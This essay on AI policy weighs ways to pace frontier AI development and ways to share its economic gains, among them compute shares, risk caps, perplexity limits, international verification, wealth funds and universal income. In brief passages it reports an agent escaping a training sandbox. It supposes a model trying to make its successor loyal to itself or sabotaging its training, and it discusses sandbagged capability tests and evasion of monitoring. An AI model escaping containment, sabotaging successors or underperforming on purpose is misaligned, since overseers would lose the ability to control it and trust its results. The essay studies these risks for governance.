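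Minimum shares would change what laboratories do more than they would slow progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that an unregulated laboratory puts half its compute into making models more capable, and that research speed doubles when research compute quadruples. The second option would leave 5% of compute for that research, a tenth as much, but progress would continue at about a third of its former speed. If the safety research also improved capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, as the AI Futures Project assumes, progress would run at about 45% of its former speed. The shift towards customers would be large, since Gan cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts in which at least 73% of compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers.

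Requiring companies to publish their safety research is meant to spare regulators from deciding what counts as safety, because a company that used compute reserved for safety research to make its models more capable would have to share its discoveries with rivals. But researchers might leave the company's secret methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at 5% and letting auditors approve some redactions.

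The nine-month lag would matter most if AI progress became very fast. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the newest model can. If progress slowed, the gap would shrink and the rule would be less of a burden, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training. Auditors would have to decide when a model was helping with AI research, which is hard when programmers use it all day.

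The risk cap is the most flexible option. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. Slowing down would help, but withdrawing the model would help more, and having to satisfy risk assessors would give the company a reason to withdraw it. The company could also develop faster when it had strong evidence of safety.

### What 1% a month adds up to

A 1% monthly risk sounds small. If a company stays exactly at the cap for *m* months, and there are *n* such companies with independent risks, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

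1 − 0.99^(*mn*)

| Length of development | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% |

The AI Futures Project knows how high this is. It chose 1% to match the example from which Gan took the figures for his three racing laboratories. Those figures are 18 months of full-speed development and a 75% chance of AI takeover. In the example, careful regulation lowers that chance to about 40% without letting China get ahead.

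But under any fixed monthly cap, the total risk goes up if pacing stretches development from 18 months to 30 and the companies stay at the cap throughout, as the second row of the table shows. A legislature that wanted to keep the total for three companies below 10% over 30 months would need a cap of about 0.12% a month. It would be better to set a risk budget for the whole period and let the assessors divide it up.

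### When a regulator can promise both safety and speed

A government that paces AI commits to keeping the risk below a ceiling and to not letting development fall too far behind schedule. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan works out when it can do both. He models one laboratory, starts from the same 18 months and 75%, and sets the risk ceiling close to 1% a month. His deadline allows every milestone to arrive up to 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted.

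Without protection, the final model's monthly hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times (2^5.8 ≈ 57). If the laboratory devotes all its compute to this research, each halving takes just under three months, for a total of 17.2 months. Development can last 18 + 12 = 30 months. It is therefore impossible to keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the research alone would take more than 34 months.

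Even 57% isn't quite enough, because the laboratory also has to develop the models. Gan proposes doing the safety research first and then repeating the original development schedule. This works because the laboratory's compute keeps growing. He assumes it doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late can match the original research effort with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and can spend much of the rest on safety. Safety research that is 21% more productive than the bare minimum, or about 69% of the assumed value, is enough for the plan to work. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. This is well below the total risk from a constant 1% a month, because the hazard stays under the ceiling for most of the period.

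The 18 months, the 75% and the year's lead are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not forecasts, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to fit the Project's example. Gan's main contribution is to show that a regulator would need to know how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe before promising both safety and a continued build-out. Nobody has measured this. Amodei's claim that such research has become much more productive is encouraging, but he gives no number that a regulator could use.

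With fixed compute shares, the government knows roughly how long the delay will be, but the risk depends on how well the safety research goes. With a risk ceiling, the length of the delay depends on the research instead. A country worried mainly about its rivals would prefer fixed shares, and one worried mainly about catastrophe would prefer a risk ceiling.

### The perplexity proposal

Any limit on progress needs a way to measure progress. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, and if it gives one quarter, its perplexity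 is 4. Researchers usually quote the logarithm, also called the loss:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the text that came next)

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Lower values are better, and in natural logarithms this range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and names a concrete achievement that would allow developers to go beyond it, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

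On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman expanded this into a general policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026) concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* that this amounts to no limits at all.

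A limit that loosens over time can still restrain people if somebody independent decides when to loosen it, but OpenAI has left out the independent decision-maker. The company has shown some willingness to stop. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. It says it did so "at a real competitive cost", which is also a reason to doubt that it would often pause alone. A binding agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also raise antitrust problems unless the government took part.

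One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects improvements in training methods. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity for this reason, and McCandlish's disclosure about the compute behind Claude supports the point.

Models read text in pieces called tokens, and differences in token size make it hard to compare companies' models by loss per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 600, but one divides the page into 600 tokens and the other into 900. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.67, so the second appears much closer to the limit. An auditor could solve this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

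Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss figures on 4 December and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he raises a more serious problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss takes no account of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for doing them well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A loss limit set between those two models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable one.

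Kaplan also fears that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

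Larsen, Lifland and Westover, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, are more favourable to a perplexity limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They agree that perplexity is an incomplete measure and that reinforcement learning might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models. They still think a limit with a reasonable outside judge would be better than nothing, and that the industry could add to it later. Perplexity seems most useful as an early warning. Kaplan says loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A low perplexity could therefore trigger a closer examination, and the finished model's abilities could then determine what the developer may do.

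### Uncertain risks and ways to cheat

The risk cap depends on a number that nobody can measure. The AI Futures Project would average the estimates of several assessors, but the result would depend heavily on who the assessors were. If four assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2% and a fifth put it at 6%, the average would be 1.36%, and the company would have to slow down even though four of the five thought it was well under the limit. Replacing the fifth assessor with a more optimistic one could let the company go ahead. Companies would lobby over these appointments, and a government could use them to punish a developer it disliked. Compute shares would be harder to abuse because they apply equally to everyone.

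Rules based on things people can count are easier to enforce, but companies can satisfy them without becoming safer. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to words containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is a trick.

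Compute shares have a similar weakness. A company could sell computing time to an outside firm, count that as serving customers, and buy back AI-generated training data. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying such data or training on their customers' data. A developer could also make a model deliberately underperform on capability tests. Auditors might catch this by training the model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. All of these checks require giving auditors deep access to the company and protecting employees who report cheating.

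### The price of going slower

IFP warns against taking any decision to slow AI lightly, because more advanced AI could bring faster growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. Bostrom's argument about people who die waiting for such cures also applies, though a year's delay does far less harm than a permanent ban.

Pacing leaves existing models in use, and the shares the AI Futures Project proposes would give customers more computing power than before. But people would get better models later. In Gan's scenario, the plan that lowers the risk to 8% reduces the value customers would otherwise get over five years by 13%. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the plan of the same kind with the smallest loss reduces that value by 4.1%.

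A country can also reduce some risk without slowing capability research, by moving chips from serving customers to safety research. In his paper on compute, Gan finds that doing this, mostly early on, would lower a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, or a 25% chance to 14%. Customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of services. This may suit a government that fears losing its lead, though it leaves a great deal of risk.

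Pachocki thinks the best argument for speed is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems and stop rogue AI agents. This is a good reason to give defenders early access and plenty of compute, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It is a weaker reason to train the next model as fast as possible, since that model may also create new dangers that its developer can't monitor. Pachocki also says the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

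Slowing down could also create risks later. Larsen and colleagues explain that if a rule stops companies from training better models but not from inventing better methods, unused methods accumulate, and capabilities could jump when the rule ends or somebody breaks it. The build-out adds to this risk because if compute quadruples every year, as Gan assumes, a laboratory leaving a one-year pause has four times as much compute to rush ahead with. A limit that rises gradually is safer in this respect than a pause that ends on a fixed day.

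Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* adds a political reason to prepare now for pacing AI. If AI causes serious disruption and the government has no careful plan, voters' anger may lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

### Rivals who do not slow down

China could keep advancing while American developers wait. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese developers make much of their progress by using methods that Americans discovered and by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs, so they would have less to copy if American progress stopped.

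So the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. The margin is thin, however. If the catch-up time were six months, development in Gan's model could last only 24 months, and the minimum productivity of safety research would rise from 57% to 72% of his assumed value. But a lead is worth little if spies can steal the models, and the AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while rapidly improving security might leave the United States further ahead.

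Chip export controls are the main way to lengthen the US lead over China. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has repeatedly changed which chips companies may sell. Scott Alexander guessed that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years. If he is right, doubling that advantage would add about four to seven months, a substantial increase in the time available for pacing.

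Chip controls have to cover remote use as well as shipments, because a Chinese developer can use chips in a third country over the internet. They don't prevent distillation or theft, and they become less effective as developers learn to train frontier models with less compute. They may also make an agreement harder to reach, because China could see American proposals for pacing as another attempt to hold it back. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for verified limits, but only if it was willing to give up some of its lead.

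### Checking what the chips are doing

The United States would gain more time through an agreement with China than by acting alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that acting alone could gain about a year, and that an agreement could gain several years or even decades. But each side would have to check that the other was complying.

Compute is easier to check than most things about AI. A frontier data centre is hard to hide because it needs large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while answering customers' questions usually requires much less traffic between distant machines. Inspectors could attach devices to the network cables to measure this traffic. The AI Futures Project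 also suggests modifying data centres so that they can run models but not train them.

Reinforcement learning makes such inspections harder because much of it consists of running a model on practice tasks, which looks similar to serving customers. Telling safety research from capability research is even harder. In the United States, auditors with the same access as employees could read the code, but neither the United States nor China would readily let foreign inspectors do that. One idea is to use AI models as inspectors and wipe their memories afterwards so that they reveal only violations, though both countries would first have to trust the inspecting model.

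Governments would also worry about "dark compute", chips in places the inspectors don't know about. The importance of these chips depends on where the agreement sets its limit. *AI breakout time* argues that each new model speeds up work on the next, so getting from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than getting from 60% to 80%. A country that broke an agreement with a high limit would therefore need little time to reach that capability. A lower limit gives other countries longer to notice and respond, but requires giving up more useful AI.

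Governments have agreed to far less than these proposals call for. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement put no limit on what developers may build. In September 2026, Altman was still urging countries at the UN Security Council to adopt shared standards for frontier AI, and Pachocki was calling on governments to make international coordination a top priority.

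The United States could test auditing without waiting for China, and before any limit applies, by placing auditors in American laboratories to check how much compute goes to customers and to safety research. A trial would show how often the auditors miscount and how much secret information they need to see. Both governments would want to know this before signing an agreement that depended on auditors.

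## Distributing the gains

Limiting the pace of AI development would delay its gains without changing who gets them. Without new policies, most of the money would probably go to the people who own AI companies. A distribution mechanism, such as a tax, a public fund or wage insurance, spreads the gains beyond those owners. Amodei thinks powerful AI could bring both very fast growth and very high inequality, and that such an economy might be hard to change later.

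### Does distribution belong to safety governance?

Most ways of distributing the gains from AI are not safety governance. A dividend would be just as useful if no model could ever hurt people on a mass scale, and the same is true of rules about data centres' electricity bills.

The argument for including distribution anyway is about power. Amodei recalls that the East India Company and some late nineteenth-century American companies became powerful enough to capture the state or act like one. Ordinary people have some power because employers need their work and governments need the taxes on their wages. If AI did most of the work, employers and governments would need them less. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) adds that people who keep their standard of living through a disruption may be less likely to support drastic political responses.

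Sending people money does little to reduce concentrated power. A founder who controls an AI company controls it just as firmly after everyone else receives $1,000, and people who depend on a payment can lose it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Anyone who worries mainly about concentrated power should care more about voting rights, competition law and outside checks on developers than about the size of a dividend.

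The argument against including distribution in AI safety policy is that it solves a different problem and can delay safety law. Equal ownership of AI companies would not stop a model from helping someone grow a pathogen. A senator who favours compulsory testing might vote against a bill that also took half of each company's stock. Companies can also talk about sharing money while resisting rules. Fortune (2026) reports that critics called OpenAI's April 2026 proposals on taxes and public wealth a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

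There is good reason to put safety and distribution in separate bills, but legislators still have to consider how one affects the other. Jones's model of growth and extinction implies that people who get none of the gains have little reason to accept any of the danger. Some ways of sharing the gains would also give the government a financial reason to regulate developers leniently.

### Who pays, who receives and when

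| Mechanism | Source of the money | Who receives it | When it starts | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | General taxes | People who lose a job and take a worse-paid one | When they start the new job | A scheme for older workers hurt by trade closed to new groups in 2022 |
| Retention credits | Lower taxes on employers | Companies that keep and redeploy staff | When a company adopts AI | Proposed for AI |
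| Capital accounts | Government deposits and private contributions | Account holders | Years later, after the money has grown | Enacted in 2025 for children |
| Public wealth fund | Shares in companies, or taxes | Citizens, through a dividend | Once the fund has income | Alaska has one, built on oil; no federal AI fund |
| Windfall commitment | A company's own enormous profits | Potentially anyone in the world | Only if the profits arrive | Proposed |
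| Universal income | Taxes | Every adult | As soon as a law funds it | Trials only |
| Public compute | Public budgets or developers | Researchers, or everyone | Once somebody provides the chips | A small federal pilot since 2024 |

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) groups most of these policies by how high unemployment rises. At about 5%, the government would expand capital accounts and offer wage insurance, retention credits and training grants. At about 10%, it would lengthen unemployment benefits automatically and support people who had used theirs up. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the country might need new taxes and a universal income, though Anthropic says it isn't ready to recommend particular ones. Axios reported in June 2026 that these ideas went far beyond anything policymakers in Washington were seriously considering.

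### Jobs so far

American unemployment was 4.3% in June 2026 (Gizmodo), below even the rate in Anthropic's mildest scenario. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found no evidence, as of July, that AI had widely disrupted the labour market.

Anthropic cites research showing weaker employment growth for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In one of these studies, from August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from a large payroll company and found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, which rules out the possibility that struggling companies happened to employ more of these workers, but the fall could still have causes other than AI.

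This pattern is a problem for a policy that waits for unemployment to rise. People without jobs count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The United States has about 7.4 million unemployed people in a labour force of 171 million. If three million of them gave up looking, the unemployment rate would fall from 4.3% to about 2.6%, even though nobody had found a job. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of national income, but it keeps unemployment as the main trigger.

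### Helping people who lose their jobs

Suppose a translator who earned $70,000 loses her job to AI, and the best new job she can find pays $45,000. Wage insurance that covered half the difference would pay her $12,500 a year for a limited time. Unlike unemployment benefits, it would reward her for taking the job instead of waiting for a better one.

The American evidence comes from the old scheme for workers displaced by trade, which had an age cutoff of 50. Hyman and colleagues compared people just above and just below the cutoff and found that those who qualified were more likely to be employed. Anthropic reads the study as showing that the scheme paid for itself through lower benefit payments and higher tax receipts, but acknowledges that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Trade also tends to hit particular industries, so displaced workers could look for jobs in others.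 Wage insurance would do much less for the translator if AI were lowering pay in most of the jobs she could move to.

Retention credits are meant to prevent job losses, but the government also pays for jobs that were never in danger. If a company with 1,000 workers would otherwise have dismissed 100 of them, a credit of $5,000 per worker costs $5 million and saves at most 100 jobs, or at least $50,000 per job saved. Requiring the company to move people into substantially different roles, as Anthropic proposes, would reduce the waste but give officials more to check. Anthropic also warns that some help suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one by tying income more tightly to having a job.

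Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, cited in Anthropic's survey of outside ideas, argues that American tax law favours spending on machines over spending on people, partly because companies can deduct the cost of AI systems immediately. Letting companies deduct training costs immediately too would be simpler than paying them not to dismiss anyone.

Workers should not have to prove that AI caused their job loss to get any of this help. The translator might have lost her job because her employer's customers went to a rival that used AI, and it would be hard for any office to establish that. According to Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick want Congress to expand the existing programmes for all workers.

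### Giving people shares

A capital account gives a person investments instead of an income. Under a 2025 law, the US government deposits $1,000 for each child born between 2025 and 2028. If the account grows by 7% a year, it will hold about $3,400 when the child turns 18, enough to pay for a short training course but not to live on for years without work. Anthropic would extend the accounts, eventually to all working-age adults, and let people withdraw money to retrain or move. It admits that the accounts grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon.

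Anthropic would also let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. According to Amodei's proposals, the accounts can currently hold only index funds. The change might matter less than it seems. The Congressional Research Service calculates that eight large companies with significant AI business make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, so a fund that tracks the index already invests that share of its money in them.

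A public wealth fund would hold the shares collectively. The idea now has supporters who agree on little else:

- Altman (2021), in his essay "Moore's Law for Everything", proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would hand over 2.5% of their value in new shares every year, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash, and every adult would receive an equal payment of cash and shares.
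- OpenAI's April 2026 paper proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Tech Policy Press criticised its mechanisms as vague, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) itself calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".
- In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take 50% of the largest AI companies' stock, once. A commission of seven would manage the shares.
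- President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes, and Axios' *Trump* (2026) puts the range under discussion at 1–5%.

Altman's tax sounds much milder than Sanders's, but it recurs. If a company issues new shares worth 2.5% of its value every year, its original shareholders will own only half of it after about 28 years.

By December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these. The government did, however, take a 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, by converting subsidies into shares, according to Tom's Hardware. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) describes this as a marked change of policy. The stake belongs to the government, and no citizen receives a dividend from it.

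### When the regulator is also a shareholder

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that this would give officials a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Washington made such a decision within days of the report, when it delayed the company's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware.

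*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) is sympathetic to the aims of Sanders's bill but makes this objection to it. If the fund owned part of Nvidia, its managers would want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible, at home and abroad. The article predicts that public ownership would increase corporate influence over government, not the reverse. A 1% fall in a $7 trillion fund would be a loss of $70 billion, more than 4,000 times CAISI's yearly budget.

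Sanders replies that the shares come with votes, which the commission could use to block decisions that hurt the public. This is the only part of the bill that could count as safety governance. But the commission would also pay dividends from the same companies, so it would risk reducing those dividends each time it held back a model.

The conflict is real but easy to exaggerate. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, which gives it a bigger financial interest in AI companies' success than a 5% stake would. A stake is worse mainly because it favours particular companies and voters can watch its price fall. A fund with small stakes in companies across the economy would have a better incentive, since an AI catastrophe would cost it far more in its other holdings than it could gain from one developer. If Congress wants a fund, a broad one without special ties to the companies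 CAISI examines would do the least damage to safety governance.

### What a dividend would pay

In September 2026 Anthropic was seeking a valuation of more than $2 trillion and OpenAI about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. If the two were worth $3.4 trillion together and the government owned 10% of each, its stake would be worth $340 billion. Paying out 3% of that a year, roughly what Norway's rules allow its government to draw from its oil fund, would give the public about $10 billion annually, or just under $40 for each of some 265 million American adults. If the government owned both companies outright, each adult would get about $385 a year.

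Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, more than 300 times as much. For the 10% stake to cover it, the two companies would have to be worth over $1,000 trillion, roughly twice the world's household wealth. Even if their value doubled every year, reaching that level would take more than eight years.

The larger proposals pay more, mostly because they draw on more of the economy:

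| Fund | Assumptions | Yearly payment per US adult |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $340 billion, paying 3% | $40 |
| 5% of the main AI-related companies | $800 billion, paying 3% | $90 |
| Sanders's bill | $7 trillion, paying 5% | $1,300 |
| Altman's 2021 plan | 2.5% a year of all large companies and private land | $13,500 |

The $800 billion is an estimate in The Fulcrum. The $7 trillion comes from *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sanders's office, which gives a payment of just over $1,000 because it counts children too. It also says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the loss. That can't be quite right, because the fund would own half the stock. Taxpayers would owe nothing, but if share prices halved, a 5% dividend would halve too.

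Altman's plan is the only one that reaches $1,000 a month. He started from $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double within ten years, and subtracted 15% for the effect of the tax. On those assumptions, a 2.5% tax on the remainder would raise $3.4 trillion a year. It would raise that much because it taxes nearly everything valuable, whether or not it is related to AI. He would phase the tax in, applying the full rate only once GDP had grown by 50%. That would take about 20 years at 2% annual growth and a little over four at 10%.

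Growth could pay for a universal income through ordinary taxes instead. Federal taxes are about 17% of the United States' roughly $31 trillion GDP. If that share held and the government spent all the extra revenue on the payment, GDP would have to grow by about 60% to cover it, which would take 24 years at 2% a year or five years at 10%. This is how Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base. But Anthropic points out that the United States taxes wages much more heavily than capital, so revenue will grow more slowly than GDP if income moves from workers to owners. If the tax share fell to 12%, the same 60% growth would bring in only about $0.7 trillion extra.

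Anthropic's growth forecasts also ignore whether people who had lost their wages could afford to buy what the economy produced, counting only how much it could produce (Fortune, 2026). A universal income would partly solve that problem, so funding it late could slow the growth that is supposed to pay for it.

A universal income of $12,000 a year looks less expensive once we count how much of it people would pay back in tax. A 15% tax on all consumer spending would raise roughly $3.2 trillion today. Someone who spent $40,000 a year would pay $6,000 and receive $12,000, someone who spent $80,000 would break even, and someone who spent $300,000 would lose $33,000. The tax economist William Gale says in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022) that combining a consumption tax with a universal income can be more progressive than the income tax. The country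 could therefore afford a universal income before AI makes it any richer, but many voters would face a much higher tax bill.

### What people do with the money

Critics of universal income fear that people will stop working. Alaska offers the longest American test. Its oil fund usually pays each resident, children included, between about $1,000 and $2,000 a year. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states with similar employment trends before the payments began. They found no effect on overall employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The payments may have created some jobs, because Alaskans spent part of the money locally.

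OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund, tested a much larger sum. It randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment made people about two percentage points less likely to work and cut their working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. Stress and hunger fell in the first year, but the improvement faded by the second.

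Most people keep working when they receive cash payments, though payments large enough to live on reduce work somewhat. Neither Alaska's dividend nor the trial in Texas and Illinois shows what a permanent $1,000 a month for everyone would do, because the dividend is too small and the trial's recipients knew their payments would end. A trial with 1,000 people also can't show how employers and landlords would respond if everyone received the money. A small drop in willingness to work would hardly matter if AI replaced most labour, but it would matter more if the payments started while the economy still needed workers.

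### Computing power instead of cash

OpenAI's April paper treats access to AI as basic to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. Altman has also suggested giving everyone a share of computing power instead of an income. Each person could use, donate or sell their share.

An allotment of computing power is less useful than cash to someone who can't pay the rent, because she would first have to find a buyer, and the price might have fallen by then. Handing out allotments would also guarantee demand for what AI companies sell. Public compute makes more sense for researchers. A federal pilot has lent academics chips and models since 2024, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster. Such programmes could help outsiders study frontier models without depending on developers' goodwill, which would do more for safety than the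 other mechanisms for distributing the gains.

### Profits that move, or never arrive

Altman prefers taxing companies' market value to taxing their profits, because share prices are public, while profits are easy to hide, defer or book in a low-tax country. To stop companies from moving abroad, he would scale the tax to the share of their revenue that comes from America. Private companies have no public share price, so he would let them build up a tax bill for a limited time before they list or pay in cash. Gale likes the idea of making everyone an owner but warns that people would move money into whatever the tax left out, such as art and gold.

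A levy on AI use is harder to escape, because customers don't relocate to avoid it. Anthropic mentions charging by tokens, but token sizes differ, so two companies could owe different amounts for the same page of text. Charging by revenue would avoid this. Gale rejects a general tax on robots because there is no clear way to distinguish them from other machines, such as washing machines.

Payments that depend on a few companies are also risky. Fortune (2026) describes AI companies as "cash-hungry", with uncertain prospects, and asks what happens to a public fund if their shares fall. Prospect adds that some of these companies invest in each other and buy each other's products, which makes the boom hard to value. AI shares could still be useful insurance against automation, because they would probably be worth most if AI had taken many jobs. But they would be worth least after a crash, when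 people might be losing work for reasons other than automation, so a country would still need unemployment insurance.

### Countries with no AI industry

An American fund pays Americans, although people everywhere buy AI services and may lose work to them. The Windfall Clause was designed partly for this. A company would promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits, measured against the output of the whole world:

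| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Like income tax rates, each percentage applies only to the profit within its band. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives $24 billion from the second band and $464 billion from the third, about $488 billion in total. Shared among some ten billion people, that is about $49 each. If it went only to the poorest billion, they would get $488 each, a lot of money for many of them.

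The promise is cheap to make early. Assuming a 1% chance of such profits by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues estimated its expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. But investors now value developers in the trillions because they think huge profits are fairly likely. At a 20% chance, the same calculation gives $13 billion, which directors might find harder to defend to shareholders.

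Companies may also abandon such a promise as it becomes expensive, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the company instead. That stake may prove very valuable, but the change is a reason to make any windfall commitment enforceable by someone outside the company.

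O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes would be more democratic, but a government seldom taxes its own companies to pay foreigners. A country without an AI industry could tax what AI companies sell there. Canada tried a similar tax on digital services and withdrew it in 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies share AI's benefits, for instance by coordinating drug approvals. Coordination could spread cures faster, but it leaves open who would pay for them, and countries outside the coalition could miss out. Many also lack a way to deliver help, since only 52% of the world's people have any social protection, according to figures Anthropic cites.

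### Would lower prices be enough?

AI could also make people better off without any transfer, by making things cheaper. In his essay, Altman imagines the price of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. Much of the gain from earlier technologies, such as the light bulb, reached people through lower prices rather than payouts.

Gale doubts that all prices would fall together. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, and health care and education also depend heavily on human contact. Land is a harder case because AI can't make more of it where people want to live.

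Suppose someone spends $20,000 a year, half on goods that AI makes 90% cheaper and half on rent and personal care. If rent and care stay the same price, her yearly spending falls to $11,000 for the same purchases, and she is much better off. If rent and care double in price, her spending rises to $21,000 and she is slightly worse off. If she has also lost her job, she can't afford even the $11,000.

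Lower prices therefore work well for people who still have an income and spend it mainly on things AI can produce. Altman agrees that redistribution alone would fail if housing costs kept soaring. A universal income could push rents up where builders can't add homes. His proposed tax on land would recover some of that money from landowners, and allowing more homes, as the abundance movement wants, would help keep rents from rising.
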